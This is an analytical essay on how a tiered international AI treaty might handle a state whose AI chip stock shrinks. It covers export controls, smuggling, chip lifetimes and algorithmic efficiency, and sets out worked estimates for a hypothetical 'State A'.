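# One-way and reversible obligation tiers in an AI treaty

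## What are obligation tiers, and what would it mean to move down one?

An obligation tier is a group of states that have the same duties under a treaty. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has two tiers. States with nuclear weapons promise not to pass them on, and states without them promise not to get them. An international agreement on artificial intelligence could similarly require more of the states that hold most of the hardware on which advanced AI depends. Those states could build the most dangerous systems, and they also have the most for inspectors to examine.

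But export controls, sanctions or a market collapse can leave a state with far fewer working chips than it had when it took on the heavier duties, and the treaty then needs a rule for what happens next. A state's move into a tier with heavier duties or fewer privileges is called graduation, a word from aid and trade regimes, which withdraw special terms from countries as they grow richer. A move back to a tier with lighter duties is called a downgrade.

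No AI treaty with tiers of this kind is known to be in force. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, described efforts towards an agreement limiting the most advanced systems as still at a very early stage. Anyone thinking about downgrades therefore has to work from the small body of existing drafts and proposals.

### Compute, and why treaties would measure it

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the developer feeds data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each pass. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Using the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. A single answer takes very little computing compared with training, but serving millions of users takes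 a great many chips.

Once a model is trained, its weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats chips and research ideas as inputs to AI, and weights and finished systems as outputs. A treaty that counts chips therefore measures an input, and the weights can still exist after the chips are gone.

Compute is the computing power available for AI, and people measure it in two ways. Most treaty proposals count the arithmetic steps in one training run, called floating-point operations or FLOP. The other measure is the stock of AI chips, or accelerators, that someone has, often converted into equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100. A tier for states would most naturally use the stock of chips, since a state has them whether or not anyone is using them.

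*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives two reasons for basing tiers on compute. First, models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws, and more capable models can carry more risk. Second, compute is physical and has a narrow supply chain, so governments can find it, count it and withhold it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one company makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, three make the high-bandwidth memory, and one, TSMC, fabricates almost all the advanced logic chips.

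Compute remains a stand-in for the capabilities people worry about. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. They also cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so any fixed compute limit quickly becomes outdated.

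A country's chips are also hard to count. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, but one with 1,000 may not be. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. An estimate of one country's stock from public sources could easily be off by tens of thousands of chips, which matters a good deal if the country's duties depend on whether its stock is above a threshold.

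### How existing proposals assign duties

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, until developers know how to do so safely. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). This would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a model close to the state of the art in August 2025, which took about three times the permitted number of operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs advance approval and monitoring, and a run below 10²² needs neither. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips has to sit in a declared facility that inspectors can enter.

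Those limits are the same for every party. The draft's differences between states are political. The United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council and each has a veto, their inspectors must approve every run in the monitored band, and only council members pay for the regular budget. In If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text with the same training limits, all parties share the budget on a scale derived from the UN's. Neither arrangement changes when a country's chip stock changes.

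In Scher and colleagues' draft, the articles on training, chip stocks, governance, amendment and withdrawal do not sort states into tiers or set a procedure for a party whose capability falls. Some of that party's obligations would shrink without a procedure, because most of the draft's duties attach to chips and sites rather than to states, and a country with fewer clusters has fewer sites to open to inspection.

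Scholefield and colleagues propose a looser scheme with one compute threshold, set by the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. A model above the threshold triggers audits of the model and of its developer's security and risk management. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the government concerned must ensure that development pauses. Here too, the threshold applies to models, and a state takes on duties when a developer on its territory crosses it. The proposal does not sort states into tiers or address the case of a state in decline.

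Other proposals also have layers, but they sort AI systems rather than states. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, set a "danger" threshold at 10²¹ operations and a "moratorium" threshold at 10²⁴, and every state party undertakes to enforce both. ICT4Peace (2026) would confine binding rules on extreme risks to systems above a combined compute-and-capability threshold and leave most other matters to national discretion. The compute thresholds vary widely. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), proposes a reference band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, which starts at a hundred times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training outright.

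The nearest thing to classes of states is a certification scheme that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. Belfield (2025) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that their organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, whereas an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor particular firms and facilities. Certified states would have to restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified states. This creates two classes of state, but a state's class depends on whether it complies with the standards. A certified state that lost most of its chips would presumably stay certified and keep the same obligations.

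With one possible exception, no proposal found so far specifies what should happen to a state that drops out of a compute-based tier. Ullah and Sohail (2025), in *Regulating AI Across Borders*, list "tiered obligations" among the features of the binding treaty they propose, but their abstract doesn't specify whether the tiers would contain states or AI systems, or whether anything could move down. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals doesn't settle the matter either, because they left out papers that discuss institutional design, where such a rule would appear.

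### State A and four possible rules

In a hypothetical treaty, the heavy tier starts at 50,000 accelerators, each roughly as powerful as an H100. State A has 100,000, so it has graduated to that tier and must open its data centres to inspection, follow security rules for model weights, report its training runs and pay a share of the inspectorate's costs. Later its stock falls to 30,000.

State A's original 100,000 chips are about 0.5% of the global total that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, but its stock is large by the standards of the treaty drafts both before and after the fall. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their peak rate, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. At the same rate per chip, State A's original stock could reach 10²⁴ in under three hours, and its reduced stock could do it in a little over nine. A run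 of 10²⁶ operations would take about 12 days before the fall and 39 days after it. The true times would be longer because very large clusters lose some efficiency to coordination, but not by enough to change the conclusion. After losing 70% of its chips and crossing the tier line, State A can still carry out a training run a hundred times larger than the strictest draft allows. Whether that should count against a downgrade depends on the purpose of the heavy tier, which can't be determined from a chip count alone.

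The simplest rule is a one-way ratchet, under which a state can move up a tier but never down. State A keeps all four duties at 30,000 chips and would keep them at 300. Inspectors don't have to measure a state's decline, and a state can't escape inspection by faking one. The drawback is that a state's duties may eventually have little to do with its remaining capabilities.

At the other extreme, a symmetric rule downgrades a state as soon as its stock falls below the line it crossed on the way up. State A leaves the heavy tier on the day its stock drops under 50,000, and all four duties lapse together. If the stock climbs back to 51,000 the following year, they all return. The rule's main attraction is that it treats states with equal stocks equally, whatever their history. But it relies heavily on the count of chips, which the untraced chips suggest may not be very accurate.

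Many asymmetric rules fall between these. They allow a downgrade but require more proof, time or consent to move in one direction than in the other. A treaty might place State A in the heavy tier as soon as it declares 50,000 accelerators, and release it only after three years below 40,000, with inspectors confirming the figure each year. Other versions could require a vote of the other parties. A tier that is hard to enter and easy to leave also fits the definition, though it is difficult to see why states negotiating a safety treaty would choose that design. How demanding the conditions are matters more than the label, because a rule that requires 20 years of proof, or gives a rival state a veto, is effectively a ratchet.

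All three of these rules move the state as a whole. A duty-by-duty rule instead ends each duty when the thing it guards against is gone, whatever the state's tier. State A might then have fewer data centres to inspect and fewer training runs to report, while the security rules for weights stay in place because the files are still on its servers. The duty to fund the inspectorate fits this rule badly because it guards against no particular danger. The treaty would need some other principle, such as ability to pay, to decide when that duty ends.

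### Loosening the treaty, or leaving it

A downgrade changes one state's position under the treaty but not the treaty itself. Finke's paper is about a different decision, loosening the rules for everybody. Finke assumes a treaty that caps the compute used in training and asks when the parties should raise the cap. A condition for raising it is a *relaxation condition*. Finke treats a *termination condition*, which ends the treaty permanently, as a special case of relaxation. Progress in AI safety research or expert agreement that the risk has fallen might satisfy such a condition. Finke recommends a five-year term during which a new organisation proposes the conditions. If the parties cannot agree on them by the end of the term, they may extend the treaty by two years or let it lapse.

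State A's loss of its chips meets none of these conditions. AI has become no safer to develop, and the other parties have no reason to relax anything among themselves. A change to the treaty can also be mistaken for a change in State A. Suppose the parties raise the entry line for the heavy tier from 50,000 accelerators to 120,000 because chips have become common. If State A still had its earlier 100,000, it would leave the heavy tier without losing any chips. This would look like a downgrade for State A, but the parties would have changed the treaty, and they would have to justify that by pointing to the world at large rather than to State A.

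Moving down a tier also differs from withdrawing, because a downgraded state is still a party. It keeps its lighter duties and whatever benefits membership brings. In Scher and colleagues' draft those benefits are considerable, because chip sales between parties have a presumption of approval and sales to outsiders have a presumption of denial. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable every cluster above the 16-chip limit. By leaving, State A would give up nearly all of the 30,000 accelerators it has left and most of its hope of replacing the others. Finke recommends four months' notice, but for a different case, in which a country outside the treaty catches up and the parties need to respond in time.

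State A could try to appeal to general treaty law instead. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. State A would probably fail the first condition, because drafters who sort states by their chip stocks have plainly considered that stocks change, even if they thought only about increases. Even if State A met all three conditions, the article provides grounds for ending or leaving a treaty, not for staying in on lighter terms. For that, a state needs a downgrade rule in the treaty itself or the other parties' agreement to amend it.

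## How can a state's compute shrink, and how fast?

A country whose suppliers stop selling it new chips still has its old ones, so State A's fall from 100,000 accelerators to 30,000 would probably take years. A simple stock equation shows where the losses can come from:

*chips next year = chips this year − failures − retirements − sales abroad + imports + domestic production*

A state's compute can shrink when chips fail or when owners retire working chips, usually because newer ones do more with the same electricity. Export controls reduce imports but don't affect chips already in the country. Sanctions can also increase failures by cutting off spare parts and repairs, while a market collapse mostly increases retirements and sales abroad.

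Suppose State A loses all its imports and makes no chips of its own, and 10% of its stock fails or retires each year. After *t* years it has 100,000 × 0.9ᵗ chips. It drops below the 50,000 line after 6.6 years and reaches 30,000 after 11.4. An embargo that began at the end of 2026 would leave State A in the heavy tier until the middle of 2033.

State A's share of the world's compute falls much faster than its stock. If the world stock grows 2.5-fold in a year while State A's shrinks by a tenth, its share falls to 36% of what it was (0.9 ÷ 2.5). The 2.5 matches an Epoch AI estimate, but that estimate covers the computing power added each quarter rather than the total stock. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total capacity grew 2.6-fold, which would cut State A's share by 65%, from about 0.5% of the world total to 0.17%. Li also estimates that the capacity to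 run AI agents, which depends on arithmetic, memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold. By that measure, State A would lose 80% of its share in a year.

How soon an embargo moves a state below a treaty's tier line depends greatly on whether the line is a fixed number of chips or a share of the world's stock. An embargo would take more than six years to push State A below 50,000 chips. If the line were a quarter of a percent of the world's stock, State A would fall below it within the first year, with 90,000 chips still working.

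### How long chips last

The 10% loss rate is an assumption, and hard data on AI chips are scarce. The software engineer Sean Goedecke has collected anecdotes that suggest a lower rate. Google says it has eight-year-old chips of its own design running at full load. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. An internet commenter reported that less than 20% of an academic cluster had failed in six years, or under 4% a year.

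Cloud companies have a reason to claim long lifespans for their chips, because spreading the cost over more years raises their reported profits. AFP (2025) reports that they typically assumed about six years before the AI boom, and that the investor Michael Burry used the word "fraud" about the industry's estimates. The Chip Letter, a semiconductor newsletter, cites figures from *The Economist* showing that the largest cloud companies assume four to six years, while others think two or three is more realistic.

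The assumed rate matters a great deal for State A under a complete embargo:

| Chips lost each year | Years until stock is below 50,000 | Years until stock is 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17.0 | 29.5 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 11.4 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The slower rates are probably more accurate for a state under embargo. The shorter lifetimes in company accounts are mostly guesses about when newer chips will make an old one not worth its electricity. A state that can't buy newer chips has little reason to retire one that works. Old chips also stay useful for longer than the pace of new releases might suggest. IFP, a think tank in Washington, found that earlier generations were used to train leading models for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on the generation that includes the H100.

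Using a constant percentage also leaves out the effect of age. If State A's stock had been growing 2.6-fold a year before the embargo, more than 60% of its chips would be less than a year old when the embargo began. If every chip lasted exactly six years, State A would still have about 94,000 of them three years into the embargo. Its stock would fall below the 50,000 threshold after about 5.3 years and reach 30,000 about four months later. Real chips fail at different ages, so the true curve would be smoother, but a state that built up its stock quickly should expect to lose few chips at first and most of them in the last years.

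### What export controls did to China's stock

China is the best-documented case of a state under chip controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute by adding up every source of supply. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* calculates from each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second.

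| Source of China's compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The first three rows cover the chips inside China and total about 1.8 million. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese buyers had acquired about 63,000 of these before the first US controls took effect, so more than 96% of the compute it counts inside the country arrived afterward.

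US export controls never brought the flow of AI chips into China close to zero. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules by selling the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips but nearly the same arithmetic power as the A100 and H100. After the 2023 rules stopped those sales, Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million H20s.

Smuggling also grew. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines an estimate based on indictments and press reports about chips leaving legal supply chains with one based on the number of black-market sellers in China and the volumes they handle. The central estimate for 2025 is 480,000, three times that for 2024. Part of the increase followed the H20 restriction, which gave Chinese companies a further reason to seek alternatives. The *Financial Times*,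 cited by Epoch AI, reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips in the three months after the restriction.

Trade records are also consistent with chip smuggling to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, describes university purchases as another route for restricted Nvidia chips.

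Domestic production is the largest source of chips inside China, and by ChinaTalk's count Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of it. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027, even with production assumptions it considers very aggressive.

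So China's stock has grown while its relative position has weakened. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that this share has fallen over time. The United States has taken 72% of all AI compute since 2022. Its share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI data reported by 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The controls can't account for all of this, since American companies were spending enormous sums on data centres and would have pulled ahead to some extent anyway.

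China is also unusually hard to cut off because it has its own chip industry and a large grey market, and few other states have either. A smaller country could come much closer to the zero-inflow case, but even then it would keep most of its chips for years.

### Sanctions and rented chips

Sanctions can cover repairs, software and cloud services as well as chip sales. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia wouldn't service large clusters of smuggled chips, and that it's unclear how easily other engineers could fix them. If losing the manufacturer's help doubled State A's losses from 10% to 20% a year, State A would cross the tier line in about three years instead of six and a half. The doubling is a guess, and there seems to be no public measurement of the effect.

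Russia should be closer than China to the case of a state under a chip embargo, apart from whatever it obtains through third countries, because it has no factory that can make advanced accelerators. Nvidia suspended sales there in March 2022 and closed its Russian operations that October, and Amazon's cloud business stopped accepting new Russian customers. But there seems to be no public count of Russia's AI chips as detailed as those for China, so it is hard to tell whether its stock has shrunk or only grown slowly.

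Sanctions can remove rented capacity faster than any other part of a state's compute. Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). In November 2026 the US Department of Commerce issued a regulation to restrict this (Kurland 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). If the regulation ended all the rentals in ChinaTalk's estimate, China would lose over a third of the compute it can use, even if no chip inside the country failed. It will probably achieve less, given how the earlier rules fared. American policy could also change again. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group expects something between deal-making with China and tougher enforcement.

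The same could happen to State A. Suppose it rented 40,000 of its 100,000 accelerators from providers abroad, and the treaty counted them. Sanctions could reduce its total to 60,000 in a day. If it lost 20% of the rest over the next year, it would have 48,000 and be below the line.

### Market collapse and physical loss

The AI industry hasn't yet collapsed, so any account of a collapse has to rely on the equation. When a data centre company goes bankrupt, its creditors sell the chips. If the buyer is in the same country, the national stock doesn't change. If foreign buyers pay more, tens of thousands of chips could leave the country within months. If nobody can earn enough from the chips to pay for their electricity, the owners switch them off.

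Concentrated ownership makes a sudden fall in a state's compute more likely. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. One or two firms could easily own all the compute in a country like State A, and a single bankruptcy might then move the country across the tier line. A worldwide crash could affect State A less than a local one, because there would be fewer foreign buyers for its chips and its share of world compute would fall less if other countries had also stopped building.

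A power loss can cut compute even faster. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before counting other server components and cooling. A failed grid connection or a fuel shortage could stop them all at once, but the compute would return once power was restored. Fire or bombing destroys the chips permanently. Physical destruction is the only cause considered here that could remove 70,000 working chips from the world in a day, and it would clearly be a real loss, whatever legal weight the treaty gives to the cause.

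War can also cut imports for many countries at once. 何 reports that companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so fighting there would stop most of the world's supply. State A's stock would shrink as fast as under an embargo, but its share would hardly change, because almost no other state would be adding chips either. Some countries would be hurt more than others. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

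### Why a measured fall may not be a real one

Anyone who estimates a country's compute from its electricity use or the models it releases can't tell switched-off chips from lost ones. The switched-off chips may be in storage, ready to run again when prices recover. Goedecke mentions that graphics chips from old cryptocurrency mines seem to work years later, which suggests that hardware can remain usable after heavy use and a market crash.

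Hidden chips are a bigger problem for a treaty. Epoch AI describes the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has proved where the others went. The gap of about 50,000 at this one company is as large as State A's tier threshold. In its model of smuggling, Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, so the number of undetected chips is very uncertain. Official statistics are also incomplete, and the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its figures for Chinese computing clusters are lower bounds.

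A state's total compute also depends on whether the count covers chips that it owns, hosts or uses. Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count, and about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China. ChinaTalk's total, which adds rented chips, is more than an eighth. Some of the differences come from dates, methods and whether the count includes smuggled chips. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, because many are available through the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be accessing between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents this way. If a company in State A moved 70,000 of the country's 100,000 chips to a data centre across the border, it could go on using them. The number of chips in State A would fall to 30,000,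 but its developers might not notice any difference.

The choice of unit can also make a state's compute appear to shrink when it hasn't. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, according to Epoch AI data reported by 何, because many of its chips are weak. Counting chips would therefore overstate China's share of computing power, but it could miss growth in a state that upgrades. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia's newer B200 has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100. If State A replaced its 100,000 H100s with 45,000 B200s, its computing power would rise by about an eighth, but a treaty that counted accelerators would show it falling below the 50,000 line.

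## What capability remains after the compute is gone?

When State A falls from 100,000 accelerators to 30,000, it loses 70% of its computing power but keeps the weights of every model it trained on the larger stock. Its developers still know how to build large models, and they can get more out of each remaining chip as methods improve. If the other parties downgrade State A because it has fewer chips, they are assuming that these remaining capabilities matter little, which is reasonable for some dangers but not for others.

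### Running a finished model

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common approximation, a model performs about two operations per weight for each token it writes and about six for each token it trains on, so writing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one. The approximation counts only the weights used for a given token, which in many of the largest models are a fraction of the total. Training takes far more compute overall because a developer trains a model on trillions of tokens, while an answer may have a thousand.

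A state could lose almost all its chips and still run a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The model has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations, and training took as many operations as 54 billion such answers. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about eight years to train the model. The same cluster can run it, because each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and the weights, at one byte each, fill 671 of the cluster's 1,280 gigabytes. Scher and colleagues' draft would not require a state to declare a cluster that small.

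With 30,000 accelerators, State A could run many copies of much larger models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Amazon Ergo as the strongest American model with downloadable weights. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion per token. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). The estimates below assume that all 30,000 chips work and are used only to run copies, that each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, and that chips come in servers of eight. They also assume that each copy occupies whole servers, with at least a tenth of their memory free for the text it is working on. Developers can store each weight in one byte or, with some loss of quality, in half a byte.

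| Model | Bytes per weight | Memory for weights | Chips per copy | Copies on 30,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Ergo | 1 | 1.1 TB | 16 | 1,875 |
| Amazon Ergo | 0.5 | 0.55 TB | 8 | 3,750 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 2.8 TB | 40 | 750 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.5 | 1.4 TB | 24 | 1,250 |

Each copy can serve many users at once. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, but chips that generate text spend most of their time moving data. This estimate therefore assumes they reach 5% of that peak. State A could then produce about 27 million tokens a second with a model like Ergo. At 50 tokens a second each, that is enough for roughly half a million conversations or AI agents at once. Long documents and long tasks need more memory and could cut the number several-fold.

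With all 100,000 chips, State A could have run about 1.8 million. The fall cuts the amount of work by 70%, but each answer is as good as before, except on very hard problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that methods which spend more compute while a model is running can improve its results further. With fewer chips, a developer is less able to try a problem ten thousand times and keep the best attempt.

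### Adapting the models it has

State A could also fine-tune its old models, training them a little further on a small set of new examples to teach them a specialised task or stop them from refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning a model like Ergo on a billion tokens would take about 3.3 × 10²⁰ operations, which 256 H100s could do in about 20 minutes at half their peak rate. Even at a tenth of that speed, they would finish in an afternoon. The job would also use a thirtieth of the compute of the smallest training run that needs approval under Scher and colleagues' draft.

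Distillation is another way to gain capability with little compute. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, and the small model learns to do much of what the teacher can. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the teacher's training compute. DistilBERT is an early and very small model, so these figures may not hold for a frontier system. But smaller models are useful to a state that is short of chips, and the teacher doesn't have to be its own. If State A's developers can query a foreign model, they can train on its answers.

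### Better methods on fewer chips

Researchers combine hardware and methods in a quantity called effective compute:

*E = C × A*

C is physical compute and A is efficiency relative to a starting date. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the operations, A triples, and a developer can do as much with 30,000 chips as it could before with 90,000.

State A's compute, C, has fallen to 0.3 of its old value. If efficiency, A, grows by a factor of *g* each year and the state keeps up with that growth, its effective compute returns to the old level when 0.3 × *g*ᵗ = 1, which gives *t* = ln(1/0.3) ÷ ln *g*. If efficiency triples yearly, this takes 1.1 years with no new chips, or 1.2 years if 10% of the remaining chips also fail each year.

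If State A's stock of compute declined slowly, its effective compute might never fall. If an embargo shrank the stock by a tenth in a year while efficiency tripled, effective compute would grow 2.7-fold (0.9 × 3). Inspectors would record a shrinking stock while State A became able to train better models every year. For much the same reason, Scher and colleagues' draft restricts both training runs and research into AI algorithms.

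All of this depends on how fast efficiency grows, and estimates vary widely. A tripling each year is at the cautious end. *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at about 3× a year from the falling price of running open models at a given benchmark score, after dividing out the falling price of hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with two others, and the three range from 2.8× to 4× a year, though they don't all measure the same thing.

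The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen faster than that, by 5 to 10 times a year in the same *Price of Progress* data. Using that number in the formula would be a mistake, because prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper and sellers compete, and a state under embargo doesn't benefit from cheaper chips it can't buy.

In the Epoch AI piece, Ho's best guess is about 10× a year once training after the main run is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. The published estimates Ho collected range from about 1.1× to 300×. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match a known capability level falls. That is close to State A's situation, since it wants to return to a level it has already reached. But the 60× is an average with subjective weights,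 and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless version of this type of comparison could produce an estimated improvement of 5¹², or 244 million times, in a year.

Some experiments point to slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over the period, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the gains multiply, the combined rate is about 1.9× a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new designs at several scales, and Ho calculates a rate of 2.2× a year from its results for runs of 10²³ operations.

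| Basis for the rate | Efficiency growth per year | Time for State A to regain its old effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9× | 1.9 years |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as Ho reads it | 2.2× | 1.5 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 1.1 years |
| Ho's best guess | 10× | 6 months |
| MIRI, catching up | 60× | 3.5 months |

The newest evidence favors the faster rates but doesn't settle the question. OpenAI recently published how well 13 of its models predict a fixed set of unseen text from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Bigger training runs also lower the error, so this figure doesn't measure efficiency alone. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in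 *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had fallen behind on scaling up and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once, in which case the jump might not repeat.

### Whether State A can keep up

The 1.1-year figure assumes that State A's efficiency grows as fast as everyone else's. Much of the progress is public, so State A's developers can read the papers and download the datasets. But some is private, and Ho points out that leading companies spend billions on data and on practice environments for training. If State A got the better model designs but none of the better data, Patel and Han's split implies that its efficiency would grow only 1.24× a year, and it would need about five and a half years instead of 1.1.

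State A could do the research itself, but its developers would need chips to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Suppose State A keeps all its researchers but only 30% of their compute. Progress would then run at 0.30^0.45, or 58%, of its former speed. A state that had been tripling its efficiency each year through its own research would need 1.9 years to get back to its old effective compute, which is still less time than many treaties allow between review conferences.

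In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) is less worried about a shortage of compute for experiments. Davidson thinks extra research labour alone has roughly doubled the speed of recent AI progress. That is hard to reconcile with the view that compute is already a tight limit, though Davidson thinks it could become one later.

Some methods are only worthwhile in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a design might save 10% at 10²⁰ operations and make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. In that case A isn't independent of C, and a state that loses chips also loses some of the benefit of good methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the effect can be very large. Progress over a decade may have been only 20-fold at 10¹⁶ operations,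 compared with an estimate of 22,000-fold for large models, although the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations and the rest is extrapolation.

For State A this probably matters little. Even 300 chips could do a run of 10²⁴ operations in 39 days. A state has to lose nearly all its chips before it has too little compute for modern methods to work well.

### What its engineers know

Files and formulas are easy to copy, but people also learn things in practice that they never write down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that this kind of knowledge matters so much to nuclear weapons that the world could, in a sense, uninvent them. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes definitions that distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words and perhaps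 nobody can. The usual example of tacit knowledge is how to ride a bicycle.

Their evidence, also published as a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. The first plan for the laboratory called for 18 senior scientists and 20 assistants. Within three years the technical staff numbered about 3,000, largely because jobs that had looked like simple engineering, such as making a gun that fired pieces of uranium together fast enough, turned out to be hard.

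MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers among them insisted that computer simulations, some with up to a million lines of code, couldn't replace human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and their number was shrinking.

The history of copying is perhaps the best part of the argument. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first American bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts that Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain had people who had worked on the original and still took longer than the Manhattan Project. Producing plutonium accounts for part of the Soviet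 delay, so the comparison isn't a clean measure of tacit knowledge, but it suggests that a full set of plans saved much less time than one might expect.

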